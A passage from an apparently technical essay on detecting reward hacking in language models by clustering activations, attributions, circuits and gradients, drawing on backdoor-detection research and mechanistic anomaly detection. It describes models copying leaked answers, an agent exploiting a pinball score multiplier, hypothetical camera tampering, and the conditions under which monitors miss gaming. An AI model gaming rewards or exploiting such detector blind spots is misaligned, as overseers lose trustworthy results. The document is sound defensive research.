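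The bigger issue for clustering is that the monitor was trained on labelled extremes. The labels also recorded which model an activation came from, not whether the response was gaming, so the monitor may partly recognise the style of a fine-tuning dataset. The experiment is good evidence that a classifier trained on clear cases can detect a signal in the activations from mixed ones. Wilhelm and colleagues did not test whether an algorithm with no labels would find the same signal.

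One of their side results gives some reason for doubt. In most layers, classifiers that used 64 or 256 principal components were more accurate than classifiers that used only 2. So part of the difference between the two models lies outside the directions of greatest variation, even though one was trained only on hacking data and the other on none. K-means depends heavily on those directions and has no labels to guide it towards directions with less variation.

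The signal also appeared at different times in different models. When the models reasoned before answering, Llama's hacking score was high early on and then faded, while Qwen's rose towards the end. A developer who saved storage by recording only the last few tokens would probably detect hacking better in Qwen than in Llama.

### Attributions, with a worked example

A common kind of attribution multiplies each activation $h_j$ by the gradient of the answer's log-probability:

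$$A_j = h_j\,\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial h_j}$$

Here $y$ is the answer and $x$ is all the text before it. The gradient measures how fast the log-probability changes as $h_j$ changes, so the product is a rough estimate of how much log-probability would disappear if someone set $h_j$ to zero. (Gradient fingerprints are different, because they use gradients with respect to the model's parameters and not its activations.)

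Two episodes on the cube problem might have the same prompt and the same answer, 24, but in one the model counts the triangles, and in the other it copies the problem ID. The numbers below are invented, and each part of the prompt has a single activation to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Part of the prompt | Activation in both episodes | Gradient when counting | Attribution when counting | Gradient when copying | Attribution when copying |
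|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem ID | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Quantities in the problem | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Other words | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The prompt activations are identical in both episodes because the model reads from left to right, and nothing it writes later can change how it processed the prompt. Recording them would therefore not distinguish the two episodes. The attributions add up to 3.0 in both, but 80% of the total comes from the quantities in the problem when the model counts, and 87% comes from the ID when it copies. The cosine similarity between the two sets of attributions is about 0.15, so an algorithm that groups by direction would separate them easily.

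In real episodes, "24" has usually appeared in the model's working before it states its final answer, so the attribution for the final answer may just point to the line above, whether the model counted or copied. The trace should start where 24 first appears. As with gradient fingerprints, a token that the model is almost sure of produces very little signal. Researchers often avoid this by using the difference between the model's raw scores for a right and a wrong answer.

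The table also has a row for the ID, which only someone who suspected the ID would include. Developers without that suspicion need rows that mean the same thing for every prompt, such as rows for the model's attention heads or sparse features. They could then detect copying only if it made the model use particular heads or features more heavily.

### Horses, aeroplanes and pinball

Clustering attributions goes back at least to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. The researchers wanted to find image classifiers that similarly gave correct answers for the wrong reasons.

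Their attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the classifier's output score and passes it backwards. Each neuron's share, called its relevance $R_j$, goes to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the output score. Plotting them over the image gives a heatmap of what the classifier relied on.

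Lapuschkin and colleagues compare thousands of heatmaps using spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). They shrink the heatmaps to a common size, build a graph that links similar ones, and calculate the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix. A graph with $k$ completely separate pieces has exactly $k$ zero eigenvalues, so a jump after the first $k$ small eigenvalues suggests $k$ groups. A person then inspects the groups and decides which look wrong.

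SpRAy found four groups among photographs of horses. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding scenery. In the other two, it relied on a source tag printed in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. When the tag was removed, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when the tag was pasted onto a picture of a Ferrari, the label changed from car to horse.

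The tag produced two groups because it sits in different places in portrait and landscape photographs. When the record is based on pixel positions, these count as different strategies, although a person would call them one shortcut. Gaming could also split across groups in this way, which would affect any rule based on group size.

The researchers had already spotted the tag in individual heatmaps, so finding it again mainly confirmed that clustering could recover a known shortcut. The aeroplane photographs are better evidence that it can find unknown ones. SpRAy revealed that a second classifier relied partly on the padding that made these images square, which an inspection of heatmaps from all 20 image classes had missed.

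The same paper contains a clear case of reward hacking. A reinforcement learning agent playing Atari Pinball moved the ball over a switch four times to activate a score multiplier, then scored indefinitely by nudging the table so that the ball kept crossing a switch. Lapuschkin and colleagues found this by looking at heatmaps and then watching the games, not by clustering. The heatmaps showed that the agent ignored the flippers completely, so there may not have been any ordinary play to form a contrasting group.

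Later work on image classifiers has extended the method and found some of its limits. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) added a score for how clearly the groups separate, which helps a person choose the image classes to inspect first. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to supply the group labels that many repair methods need. It worked well in an easy case, where half of the handwritten zeros were red and the classifier relied on colour for one group and shape for the other. It worked poorly when the features were complex or one group was very small. They also note that relevance in deeper layers can separate concepts that overlap in the image, which is a reason to record internal parts instead of input positions.

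### Clustering the circuits of language models

Recent work on language models compares internal connections, because prompts have no fixed grid of pixels. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on some task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, cluster examples by the attribution of each connection. GPT-2 has about ten thousand connections, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about a million. For each example, the researchers keep the smallest set of connections that holds 99% of the attribution, compress that set to 20 numbers and run k-means.

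In tests that mixed different tasks, every group contained examples from only one task, although clustering split two tasks in GPT-2 into seven groups. Later tests used variants of a single task, such as asking for the first or the eighth item in a list. In seven of the 136 pairs of variants, neither variant's circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other. For these pairs, clustering put at least 87% of the examples into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the groups' circuits were not consistently more distinct than those of random groups.

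Copying a number and counting triangles are probably about as different as two separate tasks, so clustering might separate pure cases of gaming well. An episode in which the model counts, goes wrong and then takes the leaked number looks more like one of the difficult pairs. For the variants of a single task, Rai and colleagues also set the number of groups to the known number of variants, because the automatic choice produced too many. A developer would not have that number.

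These attributions also depend on a counterfactual version of each prompt. On the leaked-answer problems, changing the ID would highlight different connections than changing the cube to a pyramid, so choosing the counterfactual already involves guessing what the loophole is.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, need no counterfactual prompts, because they trace what drives the model's attention in a single run. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". To compare two circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$, they calculate the Jaccard distance

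$$d(C_1, C_2) = 1 - \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

which is 0 for identical circuits and 1 for circuits with nothing in common. In GPT-2, the circuits split cleanly by the order of the two names. In Pythia, a model of similar size, they split into smaller groups by the surface wording of the sentence.

All of these prompts had a correct answer and no loophole. Honest episodes can evidently form clearly separate groups, and the feature that divides them varies by model. A developer who found two clearly separate groups of circuits in real training data would have little reason to assume that one of them represented gaming.

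Attribution graphs give more detail. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that researchers build them by replacing part of the model with interpretable features, freezing its attention patterns and tracing paths from the features to the output. Freezing attention is a drawback here because copying depends on the model attending to the ID, and the graph doesn't show why the model does so. The features also need training for a particular model, and reinforcement learning keeps changing the model.

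Several projects group features within attribution graphs, rather than grouping episodes. *ADAG* (2026) clusters features into larger units and automatically describes each unit. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model sort the 50 most influential features for one prompt into groups. Its instructions rule out groups based on the prompt's format, so the model could easily discard a feature that responds to problem IDs.

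As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of attribution or circuit clustering on reward-hacking episodes.

### The influence of earlier episodes

Influence links an episode to the earlier training episodes that taught the model to behave that way. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define the influence of a training sample $z$ by leaving it out:

$$\text{influence}(z) = f(\tilde{\theta}_{-z}) - f(\theta)$$

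Here $\theta$ denotes the final parameters, $\tilde{\theta}_{-z}$ denotes the parameters that training would have produced without $z$, and $f$ is any measure of the model's behaviour. If $f$ is the log-probability of one rewarded response, the record for that response could list how much each of many earlier episodes influenced it. If two answers were both copied, their records should match, because both answers would depend on earlier episodes of copying.

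Retraining the model once for every omitted episode takes far too much compute, so researchers often estimate influence from the inner product of two gradients. A record of these estimates adds little to the gradient itself. If $g$ is the gradient for the current episode and the rows of a matrix $G$ are the gradients for the earlier ones, the record is $Gg$, up to a constant. Each number in it is a weighted sum of the numbers in $g$, so clustering these records amounts to clustering gradients with different weights.

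More careful estimates account for effects on later training. In reinforcement learning, omitting an episode changes the later updates, and the changed model then writes different responses in later episodes. In a simulated moon-landing game, Liu and colleagues found samples that looked harmful at first but were useful in the longer run. On two simulated robots, their estimates had correlations of 0.19 and 0.22 with the measured effect of removing data, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for simple gradient products. The improved correlations are still weak, and the test covered only two rounds of training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites similar problems in language models, where influence estimates can correspond weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting data.

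Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested influence estimates on a behaviour with a known cause. After a short warm-up, Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a bonus for some early responses that contained the nonsense word "QZXBT", then tried to trace the habit back to them. Ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, without reference to the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. In two of three runs, this ranking matched or beat the best influence estimate.

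This happens because the training algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt and learns nothing if their rewards are equal. The bonus made the rewards unequal, so the gradients were large at the steps where Nautiyal had given it, regardless of the behaviour. Normalising the gradients, as Wang, Pham and colleagues do, removes this problem.

It doesn't remove another confound that Nautiyal found, which is fluency (the average log-probability the model gives its own tokens). Once the model used the nonsense word in most of its responses, fluency predicted the word's presence at least as well as any of the gradient measures. Wang, Pham and colleagues compared the length and gradient size of gaming and honest responses, but not their fluency, so gradient fingerprints could also be detecting differences in fluency.

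After Nautiyal corrected for fluency, the direction of the whole-response gradient gave AUCs of 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, where 0.5 is chance. With a fresh set of responses from the second model, its AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, so a single run of this kind is weak evidence either way.

The gradient at the nonsense word itself was more consistent. In all three runs, it pointed partly in the same direction as a reference gradient for the behaviour, with cosines between 0.11 and 0.30. The reference had to come from responses in which the word occurred naturally, because the cosines were close to zero or negative when Nautiyal put the word at the start of a reply instead. An earlier version of the software had missed the signal because it kept only the first 65,536 parameters, which covered about 43 entries in the model's vocabulary but not the nonsense word.

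These results favour recording at particular tokens over averaging across the response, if developers can choose the tokens without knowing the loophole. In maths they often can, by finding where the final answer first appears in the working. Code has no equivalent place, because the scoring program runs everything the model wrote and any line could have made the tests pass.

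## Forming the groups and checking what separates them

Once every rewarded episode has an internal record, an algorithm groups the records. Whether the groups reflect gaming or something else, such as topic, difficulty or length, depends largely on the gaming share, which is the fraction of rewarded episodes in which the model earned its reward by gaming.

### Why a small group is hard to find

The gradient-fingerprint study used k-means, which keeps each record close to the centre of its group. The total spread of the records around their overall average $\bar{v}$ is fixed, and any division into two groups splits it into two parts:

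$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert v_i - \bar{v}\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert v_i - \mu_{k(i)}\rVert^2 + q(1-q)\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2\rVert^2$$

Here $\mu_{k(i)}$ is the centre of the group that contains episode $i$, and $q$ is the share of episodes in the first group. K-means minimises the first term on the right and so maximises the second. It therefore favours groups that are far apart, but also groups of similar size, because $q(1-q)$ is largest when $q$ is one half.

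The spectral score works differently. It uses the single direction $u$ along which the records vary most, and scores each episode by its squared distance from the average along that direction:

$$\tau_i = \left((v_i - \bar{v})\cdot u\right)^2$$

Episodes with the highest scores are the suspects.

Both methods depend on how much variance gaming contributes. Suppose gaming shifts a record by a distance $D$ and a share $p$ of the episodes involve gaming. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) show in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that mixing two such populations adds $p(1-p)D^2$ to the variance along the line between their averages. At a gaming share of 5%, that is $0.0475D^2$. A topic difference of size $d$ that divides the episodes evenly, such as geometry against algebra, adds $0.25d^2$. If the two differences are unrelated and little else varies, two-group clustering splits the episodes by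 topic unless $D$ is more than about 2.3 times $d$.

| Gaming share $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | How many times $d$ the gaming difference must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 2.3 |

A trait that varies continuously, such as response length, can also compete with the gaming split. If its distribution is bell-shaped, k-means might cut it down the middle, which would account for about 64% of its variance. At a gaming share of 5%, $D$ would have to be about 3.7 times the trait's standard deviation for the gaming split to account for as much variance.

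The formula gives the same value for $p$ and $1-p$, so 5% of honest episodes among gaming ones are as hard to isolate as 5% of gaming episodes among honest ones. Wang, Pham and colleagues attribute the collapse of their maths results at step 20 to clustering, which tends towards more balanced groups once gaming passes 90%. Their earlier checkpoints were close to the best case. On the rough estimates of the honest share given above, gaming made up about 39%, 42% and 60% of the episodes, and $p(1-p)$ was at least 95% of its maximum each time. Those results therefore provide little evidence about how clustering would perform with a gaming share of 5%.

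The spectral score works well for finding a minority if its direction separates gaming episodes from honest ones. With 5% gaming, the gaming episodes lie $0.95D$ from the average and the honest ones $0.05D$, so the squared scores differ by a factor of about 360. But the score uses the direction of greatest variance, so the 2.3 threshold applies here too. If that direction tracks topic instead, gaming episodes get ordinary scores.

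Tran and colleagues also prove that the score is guaranteed to work when $D^2 \geq 6\sigma^2/p$, where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within each population in any direction. At a share of 5%, this requires $D$ to be at least about 11 times $\sigma$. They did not try to find the smallest constant, so the score can succeed with a smaller $D$. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is only that some cutoff puts less than a fraction $p$ of each population on the wrong side. With 5 gaming episodes in every 100, there could still be almost as many honest episodes as gaming ones above the cutoff.

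### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to hold the topic fixed. Reinforcement learning often samples several attempts at each prompt, so developers can group only the rewarded attempts at the same prompt. But this leaves very few records to group. With eight rewarded attempts per prompt and a 5% chance of gaming on each, only about a third of prompts would contain any gaming, usually in a single attempt. K-means would still divide the attempts at prompts with no gaming. Developers would also need a way to match groups across prompts.

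Subtracting the average record for each prompt allows them to pool all the episodes instead:

$$\tilde{v}_{ij} = v_{ij} - \bar{v}_j$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the record of attempt $i$ at prompt $j$. This removes anything that is constant within a prompt, which unfortunately can include gaming. The gaming variance that remains is roughly the average of $p_j(1-p_j)D^2$ over the prompts, where $p_j$ is the gaming share on prompt $j$. If the model games 5% of its attempts at every prompt, almost all of the $0.0475D^2$ remains. If it always games one prompt in twenty and never games the others, the overall share is still 5% but nothing remains. The second pattern is quite plausible, because a model tends to use a leaked answer when it can't solve the problem.

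Developers can also ask for more than two groups, so that some groups reflect topic and another collects the gaming episodes. This works best if gaming looks much the same in every topic. Suppose there are eight topics with some gaming in each, and the algorithm separates the topics first. It then has to divide each topic again, giving 16 groups, eight of which contain gaming. Someone has to inspect all 16, and without labels there is no obvious point at which to stop adding groups.

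Density-based methods avoid the preference for equal sizes. DBSCAN, the best-known one, counts how many records lie within a fixed radius of each record. If the count reaches a set minimum, the record belongs to a dense region, and the algorithm joins neighbouring dense records into a group of any size or shape. It labels isolated records as outliers. A small, tight group of gaming episodes can therefore remain separate from a much larger honest group. However, the result depends on the chosen radius and minimum count, and distances become less informative when records have many dimensions, so developers usually have to compress the records first. HDBSCAN, a related algorithm, scored lowest of the options tried on the gradient fingerprints.

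### Methods from the search for poisoned data

Much of this technique comes from computer security. In a backdoor attack, someone adds doctored examples to a training set so that the trained model misbehaves whenever it sees a hidden trigger. For example, if the training set includes photos of stop signs with sticky notes on them, labelled as speed limit signs, the network learns to read any stop sign with a sticky note as a speed limit sign. The network still does well on ordinary test images, so its accuracy on them doesn't reveal the attack.

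Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from almost the same idea as the proposal for gaming. The network gives doctored and genuine images the same label for different reasons, and its activations should show the difference. They train the network on the suspect data and collect the activations of its last hidden layer. For each label separately, they compress the activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis (ICA) and run k-means with two groups. ICA looks for directions along which the data are far from bell-shaped, and it usually rescales them to equal variance. This probably helps k-means detect a rare difference, if the difference survives the compression.

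On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, activation clustering reached an F1 of nearly 100%. Clustering the raw pixels gave only 15.8%, but this rose to 86.4% when a third of each class was poisoned. The trigger was the same in both cases, so the improvement fits the variance calculation, in which $p(1-p)$ rises from 0.09 to 0.22. Activation clustering also found every poisoned example in tests on traffic signs and on film reviews, where the trigger was a signature at the end.

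To test whether natural variety within a class would mislead the method, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The method's F1 score stayed above 99%. The researchers suggest that the network did not need to learn to tell 7s, 8s and 9s apart, because they shared a label, but still had to distinguish them from 4s, 5s and 6s.

Tran and colleagues applied the spectral score to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class, each with a small mark, sometimes a single pixel. They then removed the highest-scoring images, one and a half times as many as they assumed were poisoned, and retrained the network. In one case, 250 marked cars labelled as cats made the network misread 83% of marked cars. The removal step missed 24 of the 250, but the retrained network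 misread only 0.2% of marked cars. The method also worked on a merged class of cats and dogs. It didn't work on raw pixels, where ordinary variation between images was too large. It also requires an upper limit on the share of poisoned images, which developers looking for an unknown loophole wouldn't have.

In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) varied the number of high-variance directions used in the score and tested it on models that summarize computer programs. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack still worked 98% of the time after filtering with one to three directions, but only 11% of the time with ten or more. This fits the variance calculation, since a rare difference may well not appear among the top few directions. With 5% or 10% poisoned, fewer directions did slightly better on average, but the differences were well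 within the margin of error.

Program length also interfered with detection. The poisoned programs that the score missed were longer on average than those it caught when Le and colleagues took their records from the model CodeBERT, but shorter when they used CodeT5. Developers therefore can't assume that length will bias a detector in the same direction for every model.

*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) compresses each record to two numbers, then clusters the records with DBSCAN instead of k-means. To decide whether a group is poisoned, it subtracts the average of known clean examples with the same label from the group's average, and adds the difference to the records of clean examples from other classes. If the network assigns many of those examples to the group's class, the group probably contains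 the trigger. This test doesn't depend on group size, but it requires a small clean set for every class.

They compared the two methods on handwritten digits, varying the share of poisoned images over a wide range. The table gives AUC. The first two columns of scores are for an attack that mislabels the poisoned images, and the last is for an attack that leaves their labels correct.

| Poisoned share of the class | Density method, wrong labels | Activation clustering, wrong labels | Activation clustering, correct labels |
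|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.949 | 0.563 | – |
| 5% | 0.994 | 0.628 | – |
| 9.6% | 0.999 | 0.757 | 0.528 |
| 13.4% | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.610 |
| 18.6% | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.746 |
| 25.8% | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.959 |
| 55% | 1.000 | 0.001 | – |

Activation clustering is close to guessing when the share of poisoned examples is lowest and excellent when it is around a quarter. At 55%, it still separates the two groups well, but almost all its labels are wrong because it labels the smaller group as poisoned.

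The result at 9.6% is much worse than the one Chen and colleagues report at 10%. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues poisoned each digit with images of only one other digit, whereas Guo and colleagues used images of all the other digits, which made the poisoned group more varied. Gaming that takes several forms could be harder to find for the same reason.

Two other methods group examples by their effect on training instead of by their activations. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2023) divides a dataset into subsets so that training on one improves performance on that subset but not on the others. Removing the poisoned subsets cut the attack's success rate to below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios. Gradient fingerprints, the second method, rest on a similar idea. Both methods may separate episodes by subject instead of by gaming, because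 training on geometry may not improve performance on algebra much either.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) detect poisoned examples using the direction of the gradient with respect to each example's activations, in *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*. They found that a backdoored network often maps poisoned and clean examples to similar activations, which limits any method that clusters activations. Gradient directions were much more spread out in a poisoned class than in a clean one, and they clearly separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones within the poisoned class. The method outperformed detectors based on activations. This agrees with the finding that gradients separated copying from solving better than hidden states did, although the two studies take gradients with respect to different things.

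### How planted triggers differ from learned gaming

These results probably overstate how well clustering would find gaming. An attacker usually wants a trigger that works reliably, so they often put the same pattern in every doctored example, and training strongly pushes the network to represent that pattern distinctly. A model that finds loopholes by itself may exploit several of them, each in a different way and sometimes only after an honest attempt has failed.

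Most of the doctored images also carry the wrong label. A stop sign labeled as a speed limit sign still looks like a stop sign, so a network can separate it from real speed limit signs without using the trigger. Gaming episodes have no mismatch between content and label, because a copied 24 is the correct answer to the cube problem. They are more like the attacks with correct labels in the table above, where activation clustering did much worse at the same share. The comparison is rough because only three to five of the ten attempts at those attacks succeeded at each share.

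Chen and colleagues' explanation for their success with merged classes doesn't carry over well either. An image network can ignore the difference between a 7 and an 8 if both have the same label, but a language model has to distinguish geometry from algebra to solve the problems. Its internal records will therefore contain that difference even though the episodes all have the same reward.

Finally, the share of gaming episodes changes as the model learns, unlike the share of poisoned examples, which an attacker fixes before training. Settings that work at one checkpoint may therefore fail at the next.

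### Unsupervised methods and the most prominent feature

Research on a different problem gives a more direct warning. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method for finding, without labels, which statements a model represents as true. The method gives the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no". It then looks for a direction in the activations that assigns confident and opposite values to the two versions, as a representation of truth should.

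Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy this requirement perfectly. They also tested whether the method, k-means and PCA could tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model, and all three did well. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. K-means and PCA now sorted the reviews by the added word, and their accuracy on sentiment fell to chance.

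A more natural distraction had the same effect. When each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods recovered her opinion rather than whether the review was positive. The activations still contained information about the review, but it was less prominent than Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent. In a set of rewarded episodes, the most prominent feature could be gaming, but the methods don't guarantee that.

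*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) defines a prominent feature as a direction with high variance, and $p(1-p)D^2$ measures that variance. The paper's method clusters the examples by the distracting features, standardises the activations within each cluster and then searches for the feature that represents truth. This resembles subtracting the average for each prompt. With random words added to film reviews, it raised the accuracy of the 2022 method from 0.53 to 0.77 and that of a PCA-based method from 0.51 to 0.81. A classifier trained with labels reached 0.94.

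This success depends partly on having two versions of every question. Laurito and colleagues cluster the average of the "yes" and "no" versions, in which the difference between true and false largely cancels out, so they can remove distractions without removing that difference. A rewarded episode has no counterpart that differs only in whether the model gamed, so clustering and standardising could remove the gaming difference along with the distractions.

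*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports another limit. Its method searches for labels that the model can easily predict from one another. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. A loophole that depends on an arbitrary quirk of the grader might be equally hard to find.

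In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods under less convenient conditions. In one test, they gave models pairs of right and wrong maths solutions and altered one of each pair at random, for example by adding punctuation or by saying that a character agreed with it. In another, they trained detectors of malicious computer commands on data in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. No method was reliable when another feature was more prominent than the one sought, or when the training data were unbalanced. Combining several unsupervised predictors, in the hope that one would find the right feature, helped only partly. Both problems would arise in a search for a small share of gaming among varied tasks.

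### Checking the groups

A simple first check on the groups is to repeat the clustering with different random seeds and measure how often the same pairs of episodes are grouped together. If the groups change a lot, they probably don't reflect a strong division in the data. Wang, Pham and colleagues report that their procedure was robust to the choice of seed. But stability doesn't show that the division is the right one. In Farquhar and colleagues' banana and shed experiment, k-means run with 50 seeds still scored highly at detecting the added word.

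The silhouette score measures how distinct the groups are. For each episode, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its group and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The average of $s$ over all episodes is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that blend into each other. In tests by Chen and colleagues, clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored 0.10 or less. These numbers come from small image and text classifiers, so developers would need to find their own threshold for language models. Episodes on two distinct topics could also produce a high score.

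To test for that, developers can train a simple classifier on some of the episodes to predict each one's group from things that should be irrelevant, such as length, topic, difficulty and fluency, then test it on the rest. If length alone predicts the groups with an AUC of 0.95, the algorithm has probably sorted by length. Gaming may really be more common on hard problems, so difficulty should predict the groups to some extent. The same-problem comparison suggested earlier for gradient fingerprints could show whether difficulty fully explains the groups.

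The most informative check is probably to plant a loophole. Developers would train a disposable copy of the model with, say, leaked answers in some prompts, confirm with a counterfactual test that it has learned to use them, and see whether clustering finds the episodes where it does. They should choose the prompts at random so that the leaks don't coincide with one kind of problem, as they did with olympiad problems in the mixed maths data.

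Repeating this at several gaming shares would show roughly where the method stops working. If it recovers the planted episodes at 20% but not at 5%, then finding no gaming group in the real data is very weak evidence against gaming at 5%. A run with no loophole provides a baseline for what the groups look like without gaming. In the clean classes that Chen and colleagues examined, k-means produced splits ranging from nearly even to 70/30, so a group with 30% of the episodes isn't by itself a sign of gaming. The planted loophole should also resemble the kind developers worry about. Detecting episodes that use an answer planted at the top of the prompt would be weak evidence that the method could detect a model editing its own tests.

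## When gaming leaves no separate trace in the model

Clustering can find gaming only if gaming episodes look different from honest ones inside the model. That seems likely when the choice is between copying a number and counting triangles, but much less certain for loopholes in general.

### Can an algorithm always tell two mechanisms apart?

Paul Christiano asked a general version of this question in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). If a function outputs 1 for many inputs, and two clearly different mechanisms can lead to that output, is there always an efficient way to tell which one was responsible in a given case? ARC's preferred plan for mechanistic anomaly detection assumes that there is.

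Christiano's hardest example is the Fermat test, a quick check of whether a number $n$ is prime. It picks a random $a$ smaller than $n$ and checks whether

$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n$$

which means that $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Primes always pass, and almost all other numbers soon fail. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. The smallest is $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$.

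To see why 561 passes, take any prime $p$ that doesn't divide $a$. Then $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $p$. For the three factors of 561, $p-1$ is 2, 10 and 16, and all of these divide 560:

$$560 = 2 \times 280 = 10 \times 56 = 16 \times 35$$

So if $p$ is 3, 11 or 17 and doesn't divide $a$, then $a^{560}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $p$, and $a^{561}$ leaves the same remainder as $a$. If $p$ does divide $a$, then $a^{561}$ and $a$ both leave a remainder of 0. Since $a^{561}$ and $a$ leave the same remainder for all three factors, and no factor repeats, they also leave the same remainder when divided by 561. 561 therefore passes the same test as a prime, but because of a coincidence among its factors rather than a lack of smaller factors.

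In Christiano's analogy, a number being prime corresponds to people being happy, and passing the Fermat test corresponds to a prediction that cameras will show smiling faces. Carmichael numbers correspond to tampering with the cameras. An AI searching for actions that lead to smiling faces on camera may choose tampering if it is easier than making people happy. A predictor that worked like the Fermat test would in some sense not distinguish the two cases. The equivalent in reward hacking would be a model whose computation leads to high-scoring responses without any detectable sign of whether they do the task.

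Better primality tests do exist. The Rabin–Miller test looks at the steps on the way to the result. For $a = 2$, a standard way of computing $2^{561}$ passes through these remainders:

| Power of 2 | Remainder when divided by 561 |
|---|---|
| $2^{35}$ | 263 |
| $2^{70}$ | 166 |
| $2^{140}$ | 67 |
| $2^{280}$ | 1 |

Each number is the square of the one above it, so $67^2$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only numbers below it whose squares do that. The intermediate steps of the Fermat test therefore contained evidence that 561 is composite, but only someone who knew the relevant theorem would recognise it. The remainders for primes would probably look just as haphazard, so a clustering algorithm would be unlikely to separate the two.

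Christiano notes that mathematicians had the Fermat test for a long time before they found the stronger tests in the 1970s. Training might similarly find a useful computation even though no one knows how to find the test that tells its mechanisms apart. He guessed there was perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

The main reply is that Christiano knew of no clear counterexample, meaning a function with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no known efficient way to distinguish them. Even primes and Carmichael numbers turned out to be distinguishable. Christiano acknowledges that this is fairly weak evidence, because it is hard to search for a counterexample, or recognise one, without a precise definition of "distinct mechanisms".

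*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves a related impossibility result. An attacker changes a function's output on a randomly chosen input, the trigger, and almost nowhere else, and a defender tries to recognise the trigger when it arrives. If the function can be any circuit of polynomial size, no efficient defence works in general. The proof assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, a cryptographic technique that scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart two that do the same thing. But the trigger changes the output, whereas Christiano's original question was about one output with two possible causes. The attacker also hides the change on purpose, and there is no obvious reason why reinforcement learning would scramble a model in this way.

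Christiano became ARC's executive director in 2026 and still describes its agenda as a gamble. *Returning to ARC* gives less than even odds to the related claim that explaining what a neural network does is not much harder than training the network to do it.

Clustering could fail even if the conjecture is true, because the conjecture allows any efficient algorithm, including one designed for a particular pair of mechanisms, while k-means only measures distances between records. Clustering could also work well on simple loopholes even if the conjecture is false, since a single exotic counterexample would refute it.

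### One reason, carried out in two ways

Another difficulty arises if the model acts for the same reason in every episode. Suppose it always does whatever it expects to score best. On one problem it finds no loophole and counts the triangles, and on another it notices the leaked answer and copies it. It is unclear whether the model has used one mechanism or two.

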